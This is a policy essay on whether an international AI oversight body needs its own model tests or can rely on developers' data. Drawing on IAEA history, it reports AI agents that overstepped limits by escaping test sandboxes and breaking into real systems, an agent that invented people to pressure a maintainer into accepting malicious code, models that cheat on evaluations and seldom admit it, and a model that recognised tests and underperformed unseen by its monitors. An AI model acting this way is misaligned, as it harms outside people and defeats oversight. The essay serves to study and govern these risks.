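The developer picks the tests behind these results, decides how hard to push the model and writes the summary. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

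An international body could check more than this without testing any models. It could ask for the complete records instead of a summary, look for tests the developer left out, and compare results from different companies. It would also need to know that the model the developer tested is the one it deployed. To confirm this, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other, though current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. None of these checks would fix a badly designed test, though the body's own tests could also be badly designed.

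### The Hugging Face break-in

Incident reports show what models have done outside planned tests. They come after something has gone wrong, but a small incident may give warning of a bigger one. The July 2026 break-in at the platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of this because OpenAI had warnings beforehand.

By 26 May, models that OpenAI was testing had reached the open internet from an environment that should have kept them off it. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team noticed. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that staff on duty investigated and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

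Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The public learned about the warnings of May and June only on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report in which it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

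OpenAI therefore had a warning 51 days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A monitoring body that relied on public disclosures would have learned of that warning three months after OpenAI did, and six weeks after the break-in became news.

Existing reporting rules did little to close the gap. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But according to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that even the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

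The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, that duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the EU rules still do not require an independent investigation.

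OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it decided which questions they could ask. It restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the escape in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Their work still produced valuable information.

If OpenAI had been obliged to report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours, its report would have been due by 29 May, nearly seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. The recipients might still have underestimated the escape, since OpenAI's own staff, who knew much more about the system, saw the June alert and let the evaluation continue. But an outside office could have compared reports from several companies. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. An office that received all three reports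 would have had more reason to suspect a common problem than a single company, which might treat its own escape as a local fault.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face at least noticed its break-in, but the Australian government did not notice one at Medicare, the national health insurance system. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

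OpenAI found the incident during a review of past tests and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened.

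For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the news took the last nine days to pass through the Australian government. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to notify people even when its information was incomplete, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

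The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. But the case is more worrying for incident reporting than the Hugging Face one, because the victim had no independent warning. Kwon accepted that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

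With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have received the report nearly four weeks sooner, but still eight weeks after the breach, because a reporting deadline can't help while the developer doesn't know there is anything to report.

### The case for stronger reporting duties

Supporters of a data-only body can reply that these cases reflect weaknesses in the current rules rather than in data itself. They have a point, since governments could fix several of the failures without giving an international body any right to test models.

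The Medicare case suggests a duty to look for incidents as well as to report them. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself now wants the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Looking for incidents can be expensive. Information Age reported that OpenAI said, the week before the Australian hearing, that it was using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search its records for past incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations. Monitoring agents while they work should be faster than searching the records months later, and perhaps cheaper.

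Governments could also require reports of near misses. In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. They stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it was unclear whether any reporting deadline applied, according to The Next Web. A rule that requires reports only after measurable harm will miss many of the most useful warnings.

Deadlines and recipients matter too. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website instead of filling in a practice form. The White House then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a federal reporting system (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block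 of AI Governance*, 2026). But as of late November, the bills that would make incident reporting mandatory nationwide had not become law. An international body could at least give all developers the same form, the same deadline and a staffed contact point.

Reporting rules work better if governments can check what they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose their practices and the evidence for them, and public authorities verify the claims. It urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. This advice only partly helps the case for a data-only international body, because someone still has to be able to test models, even if that is a national institute.

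Whistleblowers could reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one comes forward is about 87 per cent with 200 people and about 18 per cent with 20. The chances are not really independent, since a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the rest. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation, but a state running a secret project would hardly give its own staff that protection.

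### Undeclared projects

Data may reveal models that a testing programme would miss, because a tester can examine only the models it knows about and can reach. If a state declares three models and hides a fourth, the tester may produce excellent reports on the three but none on the fourth.

To find the fourth, somebody has to notice chips that left a factory and never appeared in an inventory, notice a data centre that uses more electricity than its declared work requires, or find an engineer willing to talk. Baker and colleagues would also draw on interviews with staff and on national intelligence, which can work without the suspected state's cooperation. But other countries may be unable to check that intelligence, as in the test ban dispute over Lop Nur.

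An AI body could compare several sources, so no single one would have to be conclusive. A state that hid a large project would need to keep its chip records, electricity use and employees' accounts consistent with one another, perhaps for years. Baker and colleagues think that several independent sources like these could eventually make states confident that they would notice a violation, though much of the technology does not exist yet. Smaller projects would remain difficult to detect, because a hidden run on 900 chips leaves far fewer traces than one on 32,000, and fewer people need to know about it.

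## Would the body's own tests give earlier warning?

Nobody can test a model until its developer has at least partly trained it, so a test will always come later than a chip inventory. But a test can show what the model can do. The British institute AISI has published results that show how much tests add and how easily they can mislead.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built an imitation corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack by itself. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. According to The Decoder, the model starts without any login details. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

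Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to take over the entire network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's initial count of 2 successes in 10 attempts, which AISI later raised to 3.

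AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, which concerns the systems that run industrial equipment.

Ten attempts are a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, luck alone would produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 about a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. A register of training runs would probably have listed both versions as one model, and it could not have shown that Anthropic's models had gone from stalling halfway to taking over the network.

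Computing data was still useful for choosing which models to test. In its first year, AISI used training compute as a rough guide to which models might match or surpass the best existing ones.

In July AISI ran The Last Ones with two leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. On shorter cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

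AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months. This lag may be the best argument that tests can give early warning, because testing the leading closed model gives governments some notice of what anyone may soon be able to run. The notice matters because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add filters to it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI cautions, however, that open-weight models may not repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

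### Outside tests and developers' own

A monitoring body could also get some of this information from developers, who find dangerous capabilities too. The company's own investigation of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, concluded that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. An outside test supported that conclusion. Irregular, a commercial testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. A body that ran no tests but received OpenAI's full results would have had the essential warning.

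The body would have been less well informed about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

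Both results can be true, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding work and worse in a particular kind of cyber task. A body that relied on OpenAI's system card would have seen only the reassuring result. But AISI published its result 25 days after the system card, so the public did not get this warning before release.

### What success and failure prove

A test that a model passes is much stronger evidence about its abilities than one it fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task conclusively shows that a model has the capability. The result is a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not manage to bring it out.

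In Cooling Tower, for example, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A government reassured by this result would have had to change its mind within weeks, when the newer version succeeded.

Testers can also limit a model's performance without meaning to conceal anything. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) so that results stay comparable over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and all six on every attempt when AISI removed it. On The Last Ones, which had a limit of 100 million tokens, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit and expected it to do better with more tokens.

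A model's success on a test is also limited evidence. The Last Ones has no human defenders or security software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. If a treaty set its capability threshold at taking over a defended network, completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts would not show whether the model had crossed it.

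### One model, several scores

A passing result is also only as reliable as the evidence that the model really did the task. METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the hours a skilled human would need to do the task.

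GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it above 270. The 71-hour estimate was especially uncertain because little data remained for the longest tasks. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, the latter being more than five years of full-time work.

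Suppose a treaty required states to meet when a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's normal scoring and well above it if METR left out the cheating attempts. Either method is defensible. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, though stealing the answer may itself take some skill. Negotiators could agree on a scoring rule in advance, but that would not make the model's real ability any less uncertain.

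METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A data-only body would collect the same sort of information. METR also warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

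AISI looked for cheating in its cyber evaluations and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models asked afterwards did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and believes that no successful cheating has inflated those results.

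Scores can also change a great deal when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. It does not measure a dangerous capability, but it shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

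The first harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. Effort does not explain the gap between Astra's two best scores, although they came from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the first harness and 99.9 per cent with the second. At "low", it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

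OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described similar changes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower figure came from the common harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, still a huge improvement.

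ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, and an international body would probably have to do the same. The common harness is better for comparing models from different countries, since no developer can complain that a rival got special treatment. But the higher score matters more for early warning, because an attacker would use whatever software worked best. The body would need the developer's help to obtain that score, or enough expertise to build equally good software itself.

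### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This is a particular problem for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that behaves well during a test may not do so elsewhere. It can also affect tests of ability if the model deliberately does badly.

There is recent evidence that models can recognise tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its environment. In April AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed-off test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred one human operator's identity, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

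OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra, and says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. This finding comes largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted.

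Interpreting a clean result is the harder problem. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had evidently been able to notice and report it. If later models show much less misbehavior, they may be safer or better at avoiding detection. METR says that a traditional pre-release test cannot distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

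### False alarms and missed models

An invented example shows what these weaknesses could mean in practice. Suppose that developers produce 20 frontier models a year and that 2 of them are above an agreed capability threshold. A body could flag models from computing records and incident reports alone. Suppose this method catches 60 per cent of the models above the threshold and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others, while a good test catches 85 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent.

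Over ten years there would be 200 models, 20 of them above the threshold:

| Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Dangerous models missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 12 | 54 | 8 | 18% |
| Good test | 17 | 9 | 3 | 65% |
| Weak test, catching 50% | 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% |

With data alone, more than four out of five alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a few questions for the developer, but if each one led to an emergency meeting, governments would soon tire of them. With the good test, a far smaller share of alarms would be false, because it catches more and wrongly flags few of the 180 harmless models.

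The weak test misses half the dangerous models, which is worse than using data alone. A model that passes it still has about a 5.5 per cent chance of being above the threshold, compared with 1.7 per cent after the good test and 10 per cent before any test. The body would not know whether its own test was good or weak. It could count false alarms by investigating them, but it would learn about a missed model only when somebody ran a better test on it or the model did something dangerous.

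If the body used data to decide which models to test, it would test 66 models over the ten years instead of 200. But if the two methods make their mistakes independently, it would catch only about 10 of the 20 dangerous models, because the data would miss 8 and the test would miss some of the rest. For early warning, it would be safer to test every large model and use data to look for undeclared ones.

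### When to test

The example assumes that the body tests each model in time. A rule requiring tests only before public release would not guarantee this. If a company had already used a model internally for months, the test would come too late. The body would never test a model that the company did not release, such as the one that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face break-in.

Outside testers have often had little time even with models about to be released. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. METR said developers would ideally run such evaluations before or during training. AISI worries that faster releases will make it harder for outside evaluators to check results for cheating before anyone has to act on them.

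Developers have begun to test earlier. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that its Astra models must pass before wider internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment. An international body could ask to run its own tests at the same point. It would need access to unfinished models, which companies guard more closely than products they are about to sell.

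One early test would not be enough, because a model can change a good deal before release. The body could test at regular intervals instead, and the right interval depends on how quickly models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a body that tested every three months would find that models could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as at its previous visit:

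2^(3 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.6.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, so even a three-month interval could leave the body with out-of-date results.

### Staff and computing

Running a test can be cheap. An attempt at The Last Ones that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI. At that rate, ten attempts with each of the 20 models in the invented example would cost about $17,000.

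Greater precision costs more. To measure a success rate of around 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points, testers need about 320 attempts, which would cost $27,000 at the same price. Trying different settings also raises the cost. ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels with each of its two harnesses. The 12 results on its leaderboard cost about $360,000 in total, for one model on one benchmark. AISI has released a tool that should save some of this money by continuing a test only where the results are not yet precise enough.

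Staff are probably a bigger constraint than computing. AISI said in November 2024 that building its test suites had taken thousands of hours. It also timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter cyber tasks to gauge how hard they were. After each evaluation, somebody has to read the records for signs of cheating. An international body would need people who could do this work for cyberattacks, biology and other fields, and AI companies would try to hire many of the same people.

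Tests also become too easy as models improve. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. It also succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the suite that AISI uses to measure time horizons, so AISI can no longer use those tasks to tell how much better the next model is. AISI is building new simulated networks with active defences, and an international body would also have to keep replacing its tests.

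AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, so a well-funded national institute can manage the workload. A new body could borrow tests at first. But if every institute used the same tests, they would share blind spots, and developers might learn to train models that did well on those tests.

### The danger of running the tests

Testing a model without its safeguards can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the models internet access so they could download tools.

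On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

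In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

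Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere, partly because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Mistakes in the setup also contributed. In some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it had to exceed the permitted scope to solve the task, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to leave real people alone. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world and when they thought they were still in a fictional test.

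The episode was also a useful warning. AISI had not seen such behaviour directed at real people before, and within two months it reported on supply-chain attacks in simulations, where no outsider could get hurt. A body that only collected data would have had to wait until something similar happened at a company and the company reported it.

AISI is now restricting internet access in its simulated networks and introducing monitoring that can block forbidden actions during tests. But a model without internet access may fail at a task it could do for a real attacker. An international body would face the same trade-off with higher political stakes. It would be running the most capable models from several countries with their safeguards off, and an agent that escaped the test network could attack a hospital or a ministry in one of the body's member states.

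## Would the power to test models deter violations?

Besides giving early warning, tests might deter violations. Whether they do depends partly on the chance of getting caught, which tests may raise, and partly on what other states do once a violation is caught.

### A formula for deterrence

Suppose that a treaty bans models above an agreed capability threshold, and a government is considering building one in secret. It gains G if it gets away with this and loses L if other states respond, for instance with sanctions. The body detects the violation with probability d, and states respond to a detection with probability r. The government therefore faces a response with probability d × r, and on average cheating earns it

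(1 − d × r) × G − d × r × L.

If complying is worth zero, cheating doesn't pay when this figure is negative, which is the case when

d × r > G / (G + L).

In a hypothetical case where the government would lose three times as much from a response as it hopes to gain, G = 1 and L = 3, so the bar is 0.25.

| Case | d | r | d × r | Above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | No |
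| Testing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Testing with disputed findings | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.21 | No |
| Data alone with a firm response | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | Yes |

In this example, testing doubles the chance of detection (d) to 0.6, which is enough to deter violations if states respond to half of all detections. The margin is small, because the share of detections that states respond to (r) has to stay above about 0.42. Deterrence therefore fails if disputes over the tests prevent more than a sixth of the responses states would otherwise have made.

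Disputed testing still does better than data alone, at 0.21 against 0.15, and would deter a government with somewhat less to gain. It becomes worse than data alone only if disputes cut r by more than half, to below 0.25. Opponents of testing who rely on this argument therefore have to show that disputes would be very damaging, not just that they would happen.

The threshold for deterrence rises with G, the gain from a violation. If G equals L, the threshold is 0.5, and none of the four cases reaches it. Testing combined with a firm response would barely exceed it, at 0.54. A government that expected a lasting military advantage from a banned model might put G even higher than L.

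### What the formula leaves out

The formula is a very simple inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) uses this term for a mathematical model of an inspector and someone who may have an interest in breaking an obligation. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the study of these games began with arms control problems in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance.

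One omission is false alarms, which *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter from a book on the subject, notes that both sides want to avoid. If states also punish governments that the body has flagged by mistake, complying is no longer safe, and there is less reason to comply. Let f be the chance that the body wrongly flags a compliant government. The condition becomes

d × r > (G + f × r × L) / (G + L).

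This weakens the case for relying on data alone with a firm response, which otherwise looks like a cheap way to deter violations. In the invented case, that approach stops working if the body wrongly flags more than about 3 per cent of compliant governments, whereas testing with an ordinary response still works up to about 13 per cent. A wrongly accused government might be able to clear itself by letting inspectors in, but then the body would need people who can inspect.

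The formula also treats detection as a single event, whereas a real body would spread a limited number of tests over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods, while the other side can count the visits. Suppose there is one inspection for two periods, and the loss from getting caught is three times the gain from cheating. An inspector who always came in the same period would leave the other one free for cheating. On von Stengel's formula, the best strategy is to inspect in the first period with a probability of 20 per cent, and otherwise in the second. The other side can still expect a fifth of the full gain from cheating.

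A violator does best by waiting to see whether the inspector uses up the last visit. If the inspector commits to the random schedule beforehand, von Stengel finds that the inspected party will behave legally as long as inspections remain. An AI body should therefore avoid a fixed annual quota of tests that developers can count, or at least always keep one test in reserve.

Detection also has to come early enough for a response to make a difference. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes this in its inspection game as a "critical time" within which the inspector must detect a violation. Suppose the body tests a developer's models once a year and states can respond effectively only within six months of a violation. If violations begin at random times, about half will not be followed by a test within six months. The chance of useful detection then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, no better than with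 data alone. A violator who knew the test dates could start the day after a test, and the next test would come too late for an effective response.

The time available may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and one six months behind. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development will advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but after two years it would need only 5.74 months. The shorter this time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After 18.9 months of pause, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring keeps the agreement viable for 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unviable from the start.

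Gan's numbers are hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible. A monitoring system that was good enough when governments signed a treaty could become inadequate even if nobody weakened it.

Faster detection can also reduce what a violator stands to gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses agreements enforced or verified through AI chips, and argues that a violator facing almost continuous verification might have only hours to take some decisive action. Tests of finished models cannot detect violations that quickly. Monitoring data could, at least in principle, because meters on chips could run all the time, but secure meters do not yet exist at scale.

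### What the IAEA's inspections are for

IAEA inspectors have taken their own measurements for decades, so the agency's experience offers some evidence on whether this deters violations. Its inspections in most countries follow a model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. The model is for states that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons.

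Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The IAEA has set numbers for both "timely" and "significant". A significant quantity of plutonium, for example, is 8 kilograms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US think tank critical of the agency, explains that the timeliness goals depend on the minimum time needed to make a bomb.

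Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them, partly through its own measurements. Its technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for, with the margin of error. The safeguards objective also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA has explained that it does not have to work out what a state did with missing material. An AI body would find it hard to copy this arrangement. It could count missing chips, but there is no agreed threshold, comparable to 8 kilograms of plutonium, for a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack.

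The IAEA has written that deterrence is relevant in "very few cases, if any". Most states that accept inspections have no plans to build a bomb and mainly want to reassure their neighbours. Iraq and North Korea are more informative about deterrence because their governments had something to hide.

### Iraq before 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a large secret programme at other sites. After the war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 again listed only material already declared under safeguards. It left out uranium enrichment plants at Al Tarmiya and Al Sharqat and sites for developing and producing nuclear weapons.

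When inspectors went into Iraq after the war, according to an IAEA account, there had been press speculation about secret activities but no hard information, and national sources held the little additional information there was. In the formula, d may have been quite high for material that Iraq had declared and close to zero for everything else. More accurate measurements at the declared sites would not have helped inspectors detect undeclared material.

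A government in a hurry may accept a high chance of detection if it expects to finish before it is caught. Iraq later told the IAEA about a programme to process reactor fuel and turn it into metal, with a target date of April 1991. The fuel was apparently highly enriched and under IAEA safeguards, so Iraq must have expected inspectors to notice eventually. Allied air raids stopped the work in January 1991, when it was already behind schedule.

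### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, nearly five years late. The country's first declaration listed a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it came from a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. If both came from one operation, the samples should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel, but they did not. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992, two months after inspections began. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that the samples pointed to several operations. North Korea must therefore have separated more plutonium than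 it had declared, though the IAEA could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

The North Korean case strongly supports letting an international body take its own measurements. A body that only received data would have had no samples to compare with North Korea's declaration. It might have received the US satellite images of two camouflaged buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste, but other members would then have had to rely on American intelligence. The samples gave the IAEA its own reason to ask about the buildings.

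North Korea objected to letting the IAEA into the sites, saying that they were military and that the agency had used information from another country. On 9 February 1993, the agency formally requested access. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance. In May, the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations.

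About ten months had passed since the first inconsistencies. In Gan's example, the follower needs less than six months to catch the leader once the pause has lasted two years. An AI treaty with procedures this slow could detect a violation correctly and still respond too late.

The dispute grew worse in 1994. In May, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. In June, the United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. In October, the two governments reached the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its existing nuclear programme and eventually dismantle the plants. In return, it would receive two power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion, along with fuel oil and steps towards diplomatic relations. The IAEA would probably have to wait at least five years to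 inspect the two buildings.

Fischer reports that American critics thought North Korea had got the better deal and feared that other states would copy it, but argues that the concessions were worth making if the deal ended the weapons programme. In the formula, a settlement like this makes L small. If L falls to 0.5 while G stays at 1, the bar rises to 0.67, so even a body that detects every violation would deter a government only if states responded at least two-thirds of the time.

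North Korea's nuclear program did not end for good. A later IAEA report, *Report by the Director General*, written after North Korea had disabled monitoring equipment, states that the agency still could not verify the country's 1992 declaration. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA changed its system during the 1990s, after Iraq had shown that checking declared material was not enough. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from a US national laboratory, traces the changes to experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, South Africa had built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991. The country voluntarily declared this in 1993.

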